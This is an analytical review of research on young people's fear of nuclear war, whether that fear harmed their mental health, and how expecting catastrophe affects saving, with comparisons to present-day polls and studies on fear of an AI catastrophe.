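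The psychiatrist Eric Chivian and his colleagues worked with Soviet physicians to give Soviet children at two summer camps a very similar questionnaire. One camp served the families of airport workers, and the other took children with outstanding records in schoolwork, sport or citizenship. Nuclear war was the children's greatest worry, and they were more pessimistic than the Americans about surviving one. But they were less likely to expect one in their lifetimes, and 75 percent felt positive about the chances of preventing it, compared with 25 percent of the Americans.

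Nearly all the Soviet children had taken part in official peace education, so some may have been repeating what they had learned there. Children at two camps also can't represent the whole Soviet Union. Beardslee warned that translation and cultural differences make any numerical comparison between countries tentative, though he thought the surveys showed serious concern among many children in every country studied.

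Even within one survey, the share of teenagers who expected nuclear disaster depends on which event the question describes. *Adolescents and nuclear arms issues* reports a survey of 10,720 high school students in New Jersey. Half expected a major nuclear blast, a quarter expected a nuclear war involving the United States, and a fifth expected to die in a nuclear blast.

Whether most teenagers expected a nuclear war also depends on whether "somewhat likely" counts as expecting one. In a 1984 Gallup survey of 514 American teenagers, 15 percent thought a nuclear war in their lifetimes very likely and another 51 percent thought it somewhat likely.

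None of these surveys covered AI, but polls of teenagers about AI would presumably be just as sensitive to wording. If teenagers are asked whether they worry about AI causing human extinction, many who had never thought about it may say yes. Asking them to write down their three main fears would probably better show how often they think about it, though not how likely they think extinction is.

Researchers knew much less about younger children. *Children's and Adolescents' Response to the Prospect of Nuclear War*, a review of the research, notes that there were few studies of them. The only evidence Beardslee could cite on children under 11 came from videotaped classroom discussions, case reports and teachers' accounts. These showed that some young children were worried, but he thought the share was certainly smaller than among adolescents.

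### Coles's objection

By 1983, children's fears had become part of the argument over nuclear policy. *Panel Hears Children Tell of Nuclear War Fears* (Mirga, 1983) describes a hearing at which three children told a U.S. House committee about their fears, despite strong objections from its Republican members. Mack told Congress the same year that children had grown more worried since 1975 as the arms race seemed to get out of control.

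Crisis Magazine's *the children against nukes* accepted that children had become more afraid but blamed the nuclear freeze movement, which it accused of using fear to recruit supporters. The movement may have added to the fear, but it probably didn't start the rise, because Beardslee describes a steady increase from 1976 and the freeze campaign began in 1980.

The most prominent critic was Robert Coles, a Harvard psychiatrist known for his long interviews with children. In the summer of 1984 he told scientists at Los Alamos, which had built the first atomic bombs, that his colleagues had exaggerated how frightened children were. He said reporters and some social scientists were interviewing children the morning after a television drama about nuclear war and believing them when they said they were scared. He wanted to know which children were frightened, where they lived and what else was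 going on in their lives.

Coles thought that whether children feared nuclear war depended mainly on class. Some of the well-off children he interviewed feared the bomb, particularly those whose parents were in the antinuclear movement. Poor Pueblo children in New Mexico showed more distrust of the "Anglo World" than interest in nuclear weapons. Black children in Roxbury, a poor part of Boston, talked about drugs, alcohol and a future without work. Coles also suggested that some children were only pretending to be concerned, and pointed out that even worried children carried on with their usual activities.

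Beardslee replied with the Michigan data. In 1982, seniors who did not plan to go to college gave consistently more pessimistic answers than those who did. Forty-six percent of Black seniors agreed that annihilation would probably come in their lifetimes, compared with 34 percent of white seniors. He also found few class differences in how much students worried about a range of problems, and no evidence that poorer students were less concerned.

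Other surveys support him. Finns of all social classes named war among their fears, and the New Jersey students gave similar answers whatever their economic background. In Toronto, the students who reported fear almost every day had lower social status than the rest. The Chicago students who raised nuclear issues did not differ from their classmates in race or class, although that sample ranged only from lower to upper middle class.

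Beardslee also criticized Coles's report for not explaining how he had chosen the children, how many he had interviewed or how he had decided which of them to write about. According to The Harvard Crimson, Coles said he had interviewed about 100 children 25 to 30 times each and another 200 about five times each. That is far more contact than any of the survey researchers had, but without knowing how he chose the children, we can't tell how far the pattern he found applies beyond them.

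Beardslee, Mack and two colleagues interviewed 31 teenagers in the Boston area, once each, and all of them said that nuclear weapons affected their lives daily. Coles came to nearly the opposite conclusion about poorer children, some of them in Boston. A teenager interviewed once about nuclear weapons will naturally talk about them, while one who talks with a psychiatrist for months has time to bring up other things. Beardslee agreed that researchers needed longer interviews and more knowledge of children's lives.

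Coles was wrong that only well-off activist families were seriously concerned, because the large surveys contradict him. He may still have been right that poor children thought about nuclear war less often. In 1962, Escalona similarly found that poor children brought up war much less than richer ones but were at least as pessimistic when they did. She thought poverty, gangs, and worries about school and jobs left them less "room" for remote dangers.

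The college and race comparisons do not rule this out. The annihilation item measures expectation, and a student who is gloomy about the future in general may agree with it without thinking much about nuclear war. The Michigan survey also reached only students still in school in their final year, so it missed many of the poorest teenagers. Poor children probably expected a nuclear war about as much as others did, or more, but thought about it less.

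Coles's complaint about television doesn't explain the Michigan trend, because frequent worry among boys had already quadrupled by the spring of 1982, and *The Day After*, the well-known film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, wasn't shown until November 1983. It is harder to rule out that students in any one survey were pretending to worry. But for pretending to explain the rise, four times as many students would have had to pretend in 1982 as in 1976, on a question that didn't single out nuclear war.

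### After the Cold War

Relations between the superpowers improved in the second half of the 1980s, after Mikhail Gorbachev introduced glasnost, a policy of greater openness in the Soviet Union. During this period, Wilkins and Lewis (1993), in *Sex and drugs and nuclear war*, questioned 3,556 British secondary school pupils. Fewer of them mentioned nuclear war unprompted than in British research from before glasnost.

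The comparison uses different groups of pupils, but it relies on what they mentioned without prompting, so it is a fairly good test of whether nuclear war was still on young people's minds. Pupils who expressed concern about nuclear war and AIDS were more likely to have a Type A personality, meaning they were competitive, impatient and driven. As the danger receded from the news, personality may have played a larger part in who still worried about it.

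The fear could also return quickly in a new crisis, even after the Soviet threat had lessened. Finnish researchers questioned 1,137 adolescents in December 1990, as war over Iraq's occupation of Kuwait was becoming more likely, and 336 more on January 15 and 16, 1991, just before it began. Poikolainen (1998) reports in *Increasing Fear of Nuclear-War Among Adolescents* that the second group thought about nuclear war more often.

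Finnish teenagers' fears became more personal between 1983 and 2007. In *Fears for the future among Finnish adolescents in 1983–2007* (2012), Lindfors, Solantaus and Rimpelä compared nationally representative surveys from 1983, 1997 and 2007, in which a total of 17,750 respondents answered open questions about their fears. Fears about global and social problems declined, while fears about health, death, loneliness and relationships became more important. The researchers attribute this change to young people coming to see risks as individual matters, but the end of the Cold War had also removed the most obvious global danger.

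War has since become a common worry again. *Current global crises and youth mental health in Germany* reports that 70 percent of German children and adolescents were at least moderately worried about wars in autumn 2025. The researchers asked about wars but not specifically about nuclear war, so the figure can't show whether young Germans now fear nuclear war as much as young people did in the early 1980s.

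## Whether the fear harmed mental health

The claim that fear of nuclear war damaged young people's mental health depends on three others: that many young people were afraid, that the frightened ones were in worse mental health than the rest, and that the fear made them worse. The surveys of the early 1980s support the first. They can't establish the second, because a frightened teenager may be well, or the third, because an unwell teenager may be frightened as a result of the illness.

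When Beardslee reviewed the research in 1986, nobody had shown that the nuclear threat caused serious psychological disorders in children or adolescents, and nobody had attempted a large study of the question. Clinicians had published striking reports of individual children in distress, but they had no figures. Researchers have since collected a fair amount of evidence on whether people who fear nuclear war have worse mental health, but very little on whether the fear is the cause.

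### Worry and despair barely overlapped

Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman looked for "nuclear anxiety" in the Monitoring the Future surveys of American high school seniors and found two separate attitudes. According to Powell's *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (2023), they defined *nuclear concern* mainly by how often a student worried about the risk of nuclear war, and *nuclear despair* by the beliefs that nuclear or biological annihilation was likely and that the human race would probably not come through the tough times it faced.

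*Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors* found a very low correlation between how often students worried about nuclear war and whether they had given up on humanity.

Concerned students were more interested in government, more troubled by other social issues and more confident that political action could work. They also tended to oppose unilateral disarmament, so they weren't simply young peace activists. Despairing students had lower self-esteem, were more alienated from politics, acted out more and showed various signs of poor mental health. According to Powell, Diamond and Bachman also found that these students more often thought they had no worth, felt cut off from the people around them and were unhappy with their lives.

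Diamond and Bachman concluded that a measure of nuclear anxiety that mixes worry with hopelessness can't support reliable claims about mental health. For example, one senior in 1983 might follow the arms talks, worry about them most weeks and think a treaty is possible. Another might hardly think about the bomb but agree on a questionnaire that annihilation is coming, as he would with most gloomy statements about the future. A scale that adds up worry and hopelessness could give both students the same score. Depending on which questions dominate the scale, nuclear anxiety could look healthy, harmful or unrelated to mental health. Mixing the two probably explains much of the disagreement among the studies of the 1980s.

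Despair is more likely to have been harmful, but its link with poor mental health is weaker evidence of harm than it looks. Depressed people tend to expect the worst in general, so the despair questions may partly have measured depression. Researchers could have checked by also asking students about other bleak predictions, such as economic collapse, and testing whether nuclear despair was still linked to poor mental health among students who were equally pessimistic about those.

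In *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, Diamond and Bachman examined whether young people became more fatalistic as they grew more aware of the threat, as would be expected if it were demoralizing them. They found that young people tended instead to retreat to the view that nuclear war was not an imminent problem.

That seems to conflict with the rising share of seniors who expected annihilation, which passed a third in 1982. But the question covered the student's whole lifetime, so a student could agree and still feel safe at the time. Powell reports that Americans' sense that nuclear war was imminent peaked in 1982 and was already declining when *The Day After* was broadcast in late 1983.

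Diamond and Bachman thought this way of coping had a political drawback, since people who believe a danger is distant have little reason to demand new policies. They suggested that campaigners might persuade more people by stressing how soon a war could come than by describing how terrible it would be. If they were right, the most persuasive arguments would also take away the belief that war was distant, which had kept many people calm.

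### Worried teenagers who were doing well

Some studies found that the teenagers who worried most about nuclear war were doing better than their classmates. Goldenring and Doctor's main survey, in May 1983, covered 913 students aged 11 to 19 in San Jose and Los Angeles, mostly from middle- and lower-income families. Given a list of 20 possible worries, 58 percent said they were worried or very worried about nuclear war.

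Beardslee reports that the most worried students scored significantly higher on statements about self-esteem and adjustment. They were also more hopeful that nuclear war could be prevented and had talked about it with their parents more often. Goldenring and Doctor found the same pattern among 250 suburban teenagers in southern California.

Half of the 913 students had never discussed nuclear war with their parents. Parents who talk with their children about the arms race probably talk with them about other things too, and those conversations could make a teenager both better adjusted and more worried about the bomb. The results therefore don't show that worry was good for these students.

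In 1984, a team led by Sommers surveyed more than a thousand students at six Toronto public schools. Eight percent felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war almost every day. Compared with the other students, they thought more about their own future and felt more able to influence politics. Students who said they were not afraid at all expressed the most helplessness and the least interest in planning their future. The researchers suggested that these students might also be at high risk of difficulties.

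Lifton would presumably call the unafraid students numb. A simpler explanation is that people who have given up on the future have less reason to fear losing it. The students who felt helpless may have been depressed or bored with school for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons.

The frightened students in Toronto may have been troubled, too. Sixteen percent of the whole sample said they had sought counseling or advice at school about their nuclear worries, and 9 percent had done so elsewhere. These figures are surprisingly high given that only 8 percent were afraid almost daily, and "advice" may include a chat with a teacher. Still, they suggest that some students were worried enough to look for help.

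Daniel Offer's team studied 356 high school juniors in the Chicago area. Those who raised nuclear issues had the same coping abilities as their classmates and were no more or less likely to use drugs or break the law. However, some of them may have thought about nuclear issues without being afraid.

These teams measured self-esteem, interest in the future and political confidence, but none of them measured mental illness. A teenager can do well on all three and still have trouble sleeping. The studies are good evidence that worried teenagers were not generally worse off, but they don't show whether frequent fear made some of them anxious or depressed.

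### Why Newcomb's results cannot settle the matter

Newcomb found that nuclear anxiety among young adults was linked to depression as well as drug use. *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)* (Riad, Drobov and colleagues, 2023) describes his questionnaire, which had 15 items about nuclear concern, nuclear denial, support for nuclear weapons or power, and fear of the future. Fear of the future sounds closer to Diamond and Bachman's despair than to their concern. If the items on fear of the future accounted for most of the link with depression, Newcomb's results would be compatible with the Californian ones.

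But as Fiske pointed out, the vulnerability could have come before the fear. A nineteen-year-old might be terrified of nuclear war, depressed and smoking marijuana every day. The fear may have made her depressed, and the drug may be how she copes. Or she may have become depressed after a breakup and then started to find the news unbearable. Or she may have had an anxious temperament since childhood, which made all three problems more likely. Her questionnaire answers would be the same in each case.

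Statistical adjustment only partly solves this. Researchers who have measured temperament can compare people with similar temperaments, but they can't adjust for factors nobody measured. Adjustment also can't show whether the fear or the depression came first. To find out, researchers have to measure the fear first and then follow people to see who becomes unwell.

### The Finnish follow-up

A Finnish team ran a follow-up study in the 1990s and reported it in *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004). They wrote that they knew of no earlier one. Between December 4, 1990, and January 16, 1991, as the Gulf War approached, 1,518 students at ten high schools in Helsinki and Jyväskylä, with an average age of just under 17, filled in a questionnaire in class. One question was how often they had feared nuclear war in the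 past four weeks.

The researchers contacted the students again in 1995. They could follow only the 709 who had agreed to give their names and addresses, or 47 percent of those with usable answers. Of those 709, 92 percent replied. The researchers excluded 23 people who had used mental health services in 1991 or earlier, because they wanted to study new problems, and dropped a few incomplete questionnaires. That left 626 people, 400 of them women.

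In 1995 these people took the General Health Questionnaire, a widely used screening test for anxiety, depression and related problems. The team used a version with 36 questions about problems such as strain, sleeplessness and loss of confidence. A score of 5 or more indicates a probable common mental disorder. This threshold is fairly low, and 31 percent of the whole group reached it.

| How often they feared nuclear war in 1990–91 | People | Probable cases in 1995 | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
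|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 63 (24%) | 1 (comparison group) |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 72 (32%) | 1.35 (0.88 to 2.05) |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 59 (42%) | 2.01 (1.26 to 3.21) |

Among people who had feared nuclear war every week, 59 were probable cases and 82 were not, so the odds of being a probable case were 59 divided by 82, or 0.72. Among people who had never feared it, 63 were probable cases and 199 were not, so the odds were 0.32. The odds ratio, which is the first figure divided by the second, was about 2.3. It fell to about 2 after the researchers adjusted for general anxiety and for what they called immature defense style, a tendency to cope through habits such as denial, projection and acting out.

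An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds doubled, which is different from the risk doubling. Before adjustment, 42 percent of the weekly group were probable cases, about 1.7 times the 24 percent in the group that never feared war. More than half of those who had been afraid every week were not probable cases five years later. For people who had been afraid less than once a week, the adjusted result is compatible with no difference.

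Nuclear fear was also a weaker predictor than trait anxiety, a general tendency to feel anxious, which the researchers had measured in the first questionnaire. After adjustment for nuclear fear and defense style, the most anxious students had about 4.5 times the odds of being a probable case that the least anxious students had. Even if weekly fear caused the entire difference between 42 and 24 percent, it would account for only about 25 of the 194 probable cases.

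Poikolainen and colleagues suggest that frequent fear of nuclear war may have helped cause the later disorders, or that it may have been an early sign of an underlying vulnerability that caused both the fear and the disorders. The phrase "increases the risk" in their title suggests the first explanation, but their conclusion leaves both open.

There is a reasonable case that the fear caused the later problems. It came before the problems found by the 1995 test, which is designed to detect recent changes in how people feel. The team began with a long list of other possible influences, including self-esteem, stressful life events, social support and physical symptoms, and nuclear fear still predicted later problems. Adjustment lowered the odds ratio only from 2.3 to 2, and the researchers argue that they would have expected a bigger drop if a hidden factor explained the whole result.

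That last argument depends on accurate measurements. A short questionnaire measures temperament imperfectly, so some of temperament's influence will remain after adjustment. The students also did not take the General Health Questionnaire in 1990, so the researchers can't be sure that those who scored badly in 1995 had been well in 1990. Leaving out people who had used mental health services does not remove unhappy teenagers who never told a doctor.

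The timing also favors the vulnerability reading. The first questionnaire recorded four weeks of fear during a crisis that soon ended without a nuclear attack, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union no longer existed. The fear could have caused problems in 1995 only if it did lasting damage or continued after much of the reason for it had gone. It seems more likely that a teenager who was quick to fear a remote war was also easily distressed by other things in her early twenties. The study can't rule out that both readings are partly right.

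The low consent rate is less of a problem than it appears. Students who gave their names were similar to those who stayed anonymous in anxiety, depression, self-esteem and several other respects, although they reported slightly more physical symptoms. The researchers do not list nuclear fear among the things they compared. But even if the two groups differed in how many students were afraid, this would distort the comparison between afraid and unafraid students only if fear and later illness were related differently among those who stayed anonymous.

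The Finnish result makes it harder to treat concern as harmless. The Finnish team asked students how often they feared nuclear war, which is much closer to Diamond and Bachman's measure of concern than to their measure of despair, and frequent fear predicted later distress. The most likely reason this result differs from those in California and Toronto is that the Finnish team measured symptoms instead of confidence and engagement. A politically engaged teenager who is afraid every week could score well on the Californian measures and still have the symptoms the Finnish team measured.

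### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 let researchers study war fear with better tests for anxiety and depression. Hajek, Kretzler and König (2022), in *Fear of war and mental health in Germany*, surveyed 3,091 adults online in the third week of March. The sample matched the population by age, sex and region. People rated how worried they were about the outbreak of a nuclear war, from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), and filled in standard screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety.

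Each extra point of nuclear fear was associated with 22 percent higher odds of probable depression and 54 percent higher odds of probable anxiety, after the researchers adjusted for health, lifestyle and social background. When they also adjusted for anxiety about the coronavirus, the figures fell to 14 and 47 percent. So people who were anxious about one danger were somewhat more likely to be anxious about the other, but this overlap explained only part of the link.

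People could have a lot of fear and still be well. Germans without probable anxiety averaged 2.3 out of 4 for fear of nuclear war, compared with 2.9 among those with it. The results for conventional war were very similar, which suggests that the prospect of nuclear destruction had no special effect. However, most people who feared one kind of war also feared the other.

The share of German adults with probable depression was 23 percent, up from 20 percent in a similar survey in late summer 2021, and the share with probable anxiety had risen from 13 to 16 percent. The researchers attribute these increases mainly to the combined burden of the pandemic and the war, so the increases don't measure the effect of the war alone. The researchers also accept that depression and anxiety could make people more afraid of war.

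Riad and colleagues found similar links among 591 university students in the Czech Republic in March and April 2022. Students who said they often felt depressed at the possibility of a nuclear war tended to score higher for general anxiety (a correlation of 0.38) and for depression (0.27). Both correlations are moderate on a scale from −1 to 1. Some overlap was inevitable, because students who were already depressed may well have agreed with a statement that begins "I often feel depressed".

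The Czech results on beliefs are more useful. Almost two-thirds of the students agreed that mankind seemed to be on a sure path to self-destruction, which resembles nuclear despair. Those who agreed averaged 9.4 out of 27 for depressive symptoms, against 6.6 for those who disagreed. Students who thought a nuclear war in their lifetimes very likely were also more anxious and depressed than the others. These results fit Diamond and Bachman's finding that despair is associated with poor mental health, but they have the same weakness. Depression makes people pessimistic, so it may have caused these beliefs.

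The Czech students volunteered, mostly after seeing the survey on social media, and the researchers warn that distressed students may have been more likely to take part. Neither 2022 study followed people over time, so the Finnish study is still the best evidence on whether fear worsens mental health or poor mental health increases fear.

### Distress about an AI catastrophe

In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53 percent thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reports that most Americans gave a similar answer in a Politico poll in September 2026. Despite the word "terrified" in that headline, the polls measured expectation, not worry.

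A survey that did ask about worry found less of it. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023, and most disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Some of the difference is probably due to the question and some to the date, because AI has advanced enormously since then. Guingrich and Graziano also found that lonelier and more neurotic people had less favorable views of AI's effect on the world, as we would expect if temperament influences how threatening AI seems.

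The largest study to compare AI anxiety with mental health, *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* (Hajek, Zwar and colleagues, 2025), is only partly about catastrophe. It surveyed 3,270 adults in January 2025. People with more AI anxiety had more symptoms of depression (a correlation of 0.32) and of general anxiety (0.34), and were somewhat less satisfied with their lives.

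However, only two of the scale's 21 items come close to describing a catastrophe: a fear that AI could get out of control and malfunction, and a fear that it could lead to robots becoming autonomous. Most of the others concern learning to use AI, losing jobs to it, becoming lazy or finding humanlike robots creepy. Someone who is nervous about learning to use AI could get a high score without ever having considered human extinction. The correlations are also close to those for nuclear fear among the Czech students, perhaps because generally anxious people report more of almost any specific fear researchers ask about.

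In *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the deeper fear directly with an online questionnaire in Saudi Arabia, but they too surveyed people only once.

Psychiatrists have started to describe fear of an AI catastrophe as a distinct kind of worry. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026), a review of the research, lists "existential and catastrophic" anxiety as one of five types, alongside worries about skills, jobs, loss of control and human identity. Jo describes AI anxiety as a stress response that can make existing vulnerabilities worse, not as a diagnosis. She finds little evidence that it causes mental disorders and calls for studies that follow people over time. Her view is close to the vulnerability reading of the Finnish study, but adds that the fear may worsen problems a person already has.

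Therapists report more clients with fears about AI. Coleman (2026), in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*, cites a Silicon Valley therapist who now regularly discusses such fears at work. The therapy company Thriveworks found that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI in general, according to KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026). Neither report can show how many people are distressed about extinction in particular, and people in therapy are more likely than others to be struggling already.

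The nuclear studies suggest that most people who expect an AI catastrophe will not become ill because of it. Those who think about it every week will probably have somewhat higher rates of anxiety and depression, and much of that difference will come from how anxious they already were. We should be more concerned about people who have lost hope than about those who worry but still make plans, though hopelessness may be a symptom of depression as well as a cause.

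Diamond and Bachman's idea of despair needs care when applied to AI, because it included a belief in probable annihilation. A researcher who copied their method would count anyone with a high p(doom) as partway to despair. Many teenagers in 1982 may have been expressing a mood when they agreed that annihilation was coming, but a software engineer who has read the technical arguments and arrived at 60 percent may be in good spirits. To find out whether such estimates go with poor mental health, researchers would need to ask separately how likely people think catastrophe is, how often they worry about it and how hopeful they are, and to measure their mental health both at the start and years later.

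Timing could also make the fear of AI harder to live with. Young Americans in the early 1980s could believe that a nuclear war would come in their lifetimes and still tell themselves it wasn't close. SmarterArticles reports that in September 2026 a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above one in ten. People who accept a forecast like that can't reassure themselves that the danger is decades away. They may become more distressed than we would expect from the nuclear studies, or they may gradually persuade themselves that the date is further off.

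## Saving and spending when the future looks short

People save for retirement because they expect to reach it, so someone who thinks the world may end first has a reason to spend more now. In the 1980s a few economists looked for this effect of nuclear fear in saving rates, which, unlike poll answers, don't depend on how a question is worded. They found that people who expected a war tended to save less, although some of their estimates were too large to believe.

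### Why a yearly risk acts like impatience

Economists measure impatience with a discount rate, the percentage by which people value a benefit less for each year they have to wait for it. With a discount rate of ρ, a benefit *t* years away is worth 1/(1 + ρ)^*t* as much as the same benefit today. Now add a yearly risk, *h*, of a catastrophe that would kill the saver. Her chance of being alive to enjoy the benefit is (1 − *h*)^*t*, so its value to her today becomes:

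((1 − *h*)/(1 + ρ))^*t*

When both rates are small, this is almost the same as raising the discount rate from ρ to ρ + *h*. A woman with a 2 percent discount rate who sees a 6.7 percent yearly risk should make the same choices as a woman who sees no risk but has a discount rate of about 9.3 percent, so nobody could tell from their savings which of them was afraid.

A 50 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years amounts to a yearly risk of 6.7 percent. If the first woman invests a dollar for thirty years at 5 percent above inflation, it will grow to $4.32. But if the risk stays the same, she has only a 12.5 percent chance of surviving all three decades, so the expected value of her investment is $0.54. By this calculation, she would do better to spend the dollar now.

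| Chance of catastrophe within ten years | Yearly risk | Chance of surviving thirty years | Expected value of $1 invested for thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | $4.32 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 73% | $3.15 |
| 25% | 2.8% | 42% | $1.82 |
| 50% | 6.7% | 12.5% | $0.54 |

An investment earning 5 percent a year breaks even when the yearly risk of catastrophe is about 4.8 percent, or 39 percent per decade. When Gallup asked Americans at the end of 1983 about the chance of a world war within ten years, about half gave answers above 39 percent. But the one-in-three lifetime chance that people gave in Fiske's Pittsburgh survey is only about 1 percent a year. A risk that size has about the same effect as earning 4 percent on savings instead of 5, which gives people little reason to cash in a pension.

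The 54-cent figure also depends on the danger continuing at the same rate. Some people expect the danger from AI to be over within a decade or so, because by then either AI will have killed everyone or someone will have learned to make it safe. If the whole 50 percent risk falls in the first ten years, the woman has an even chance of reaching retirement and her dollar has an expected value of $2.16. Two people who both put the risk at 50 percent by 2036 can therefore have good reasons to save very different amounts.

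Even a saver who accepts the 54 cents shouldn't stop saving altogether, because an extra dollar is worth more to people who have little money. Suppose a woman with no pension receives $90,000 and, if she were sure of surviving, would spend half now and invest half for her retirement in thirty years. Economists often assume that doubling a person's spending does her the same amount of good whether she starts out rich or poor. On that assumption, a 12.5 percent chance of survival should lower the amount she invests from $45,000 to $10,000. If the world survives, she will have about $43,000 to live on in retirement, whereas she would have nothing if she had saved nothing.

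A catastrophe that kills everyone should reduce saving more than an ordinary fatal illness does, since a dying parent can still leave money to her children. The abstract of a National Science Foundation grant, reproduced on Grantome, makes this point about nuclear war. People who think a war is likely have less reason to save for either retirement or a bequest.

### Three tests of the idea

Joel Slemrod, an economist at the University of Michigan, first proposed in 1982 that fear of nuclear war reduced saving. He tested this in *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War* (1986) by adding a measure of the nuclear threat to a standard equation for predicting the American saving rate. One measure was the Doomsday Clock, on which the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists use minutes to midnight to show how close they think the world is to disaster. Another was an index of how much the press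 wrote about nuclear war. Whichever measure he used, Americans saved substantially less when the threat was higher, though he did not regard this as conclusive.

The Clock is a poor measure of what savers thought. It records the judgment of a few editors, who moved it only about a dozen times between 1947 and the mid-1980s. They left it at seven minutes to midnight from 1960 until 1963, through the Berlin and Cuban crises, although by 1961 many more Americans had come to expect a world war. Because the Clock changed so rarely, it could easily correlate by chance with anything else that rose and fell over those decades, such as inflation. The press index probably follows public attention more closely, but people can pay attention to the threat of war without expecting one.

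Slemrod's second test, *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* (1988), compared twenty industrial countries. It used polls in which Gallup's affiliates asked people to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years from 0 to 10. This measures expectation, despite the word "fear" in the title. Slemrod compared the share of people in each country who rated the chance at 50 percent or more with the country's net private saving rate from 1981 to 1984, which is roughly the share of income that households and businesses saved.

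Before adjusting for other factors, the share of people expecting a war was moderately correlated with a lower saving rate. In countries where that share was 10 percentage points higher, the saving rate was about 2.5 points lower. The difference grew to 4.1 points when Slemrod adjusted for economic growth, the shares of old and young people, the generosity of public pensions and the share of older men still working. The version he published two years later (Slemrod, 1990) used nineteen countries and also found a difference of 4.1 points.

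Fear of war faded during the 1980s. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more fell from 52 percent at the end of 1983 to 29 percent in 1989. For the third test, Slemrod and the political scientist Bruce Russett analyzed telephone surveys of individuals from April and October 1990 (*Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, 1992). People who thought a nuclear war more likely were less likely to be adding to their savings and more likely to be running them down. They also tended to report less favorable changes in their saving and to have less ambitious plans for it. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics.

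This is the best evidence of the three, because it compares people who lived under the same tax laws, banks and pension system. But everyone answered in the same year, 1990, which was unusual. The Cold War was ending, so people who still expected a nuclear war may have been gloomy in ways that even good psychological questions would not measure. By October, Iraq had invaded Kuwait and the United States was in a recession, which gave people who followed the news two reasons to be pessimistic.

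According to Slemrod, an earlier study by Russett and Miles Lackey found no consistent link between saving and fear of war over time in several advanced countries. But when they used a national survey of American voters, they found that, among people who saved anything, those who feared nuclear war more saved less. The economists Patric Hendershott and Joe Peek found that fear tended to lower American saving under several definitions of saving.

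### Why the estimates are probably too large

In the 1986 polls, 49 percent of Americans and 15 percent of Japanese put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50 percent or more. By the 4.1-point estimate, that 34-point difference in fear would make the American saving rate about 14 percentage points lower than the Japanese rate. The actual gap in 1981–84 was only 9.7 points (19.3 percent in Japan and 9.6 percent in the United States), so the estimated effect of fear is larger than the entire gap.

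The comparison is slightly unfair because the polls and the saving rates come from different years. In the 1981–84 polls, excluding people with no opinion, the figures were 54.5 percent for the United States and 38 percent for Japan. These figures imply a difference of about 7 points in saving rates. That would still leave only about 3 points to be explained by all other differences between the two economies, including taxes, pensions, house prices and how easy it was to borrow.

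It is also hard to see how individuals could produce an effect of this size. If an extra tenth of the population, with average incomes, came to expect a war and nobody else changed how much they saved, that tenth would have to cut their own saving rate by 41 percentage points to lower the national rate by 4.1. Outside Luxembourg, none of the countries in the study saved as much as 20 percent, so these people would have had to borrow heavily. Slemrod's measure could reflect a wider shift, in which people who put the chance of war at 20 or 30 percent also become more afraid. Even so, the formula would predict a much smaller effect, because a change of a percentage point or two in yearly risk matters little to most savers.

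American history after 1983 doesn't fit the estimate either. The share of Americans who expected a war fell by 23 points between 1983 and 1989, which should have raised the saving rate by more than 9 points. Instead, households were saving a smaller share of their income by the end of the decade. Other influences may have pushed saving down, but they would have had to be enormous to outweigh a rise of that size.

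The comparison of countries was statistically fragile too. Slemrod estimated the effects of six influences from only twenty countries. He gave larger countries more weight, reasonably assuming that their averages were more reliable. When he weighted all countries equally, the estimate fell from 4.1 to about 2.2 points, and he could no longer distinguish it from zero. In that version, Luxembourg, which saved 34.5 percent of its income, counted as much as the United States.

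Slemrod's equation also explained very little about saving when it left out the war question. His estimates for the usual influences, such as age and pensions, differed from earlier researchers' and changed drastically when he used only the twelve countries in an earlier study. Because the equation doesn't reliably detect the effect of having more pensioners, it is hard to trust it to isolate the effect of fear.

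The result held when he adjusted for national income and military spending, and when he left out the United States, which had the highest expectation of war and one of the lowest saving rates. But he could not adjust for national mood. People in some countries may be more pessimistic about most things and also save less, for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons. He also pointed out that "world war" may mean something milder in some languages than in others.

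Expecting nuclear war probably lowered saving somewhat, since the individual surveys match the theory. But there is no good estimate of how much, and 4.1 points is too high to use in a prediction about AI.

### Can money show what people believe?

Economists like to settle disagreements by asking people to bet. Suppose a computer scientist says there is a 50 percent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036, and a skeptic offers her a bet at even odds. Even if she is sincere, she has no reason to accept, because she would have to pay if she were wrong and nobody would be alive to pay her if she were right. We therefore can't infer what she believes from her refusal.

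A loan partly solves the problem, because the skeptic pays the pessimist now and gets back a larger sum if the world still exists on an agreed date. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that AI will probably kill everyone. Caplan paid him $100 in 2017, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survives to 2030.

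For someone who values spending now and later equally, borrowing $100 and repaying $200 is a good deal only if the chance of doom before the repayment is due is above 50 percent. In general, the chance must exceed 1 minus the ratio of the sum received to the sum repaid.

However, doubling the money in thirteen years means paying interest of about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, which is no more than many people pay on ordinary loans, so someone who simply wanted the money sooner might accept the same terms. The pessimist also needs something worthwhile to spend the money on before the end, and the lender has to trust her to keep enough to repay it, which is harder to do if she truly expects the world to end first.

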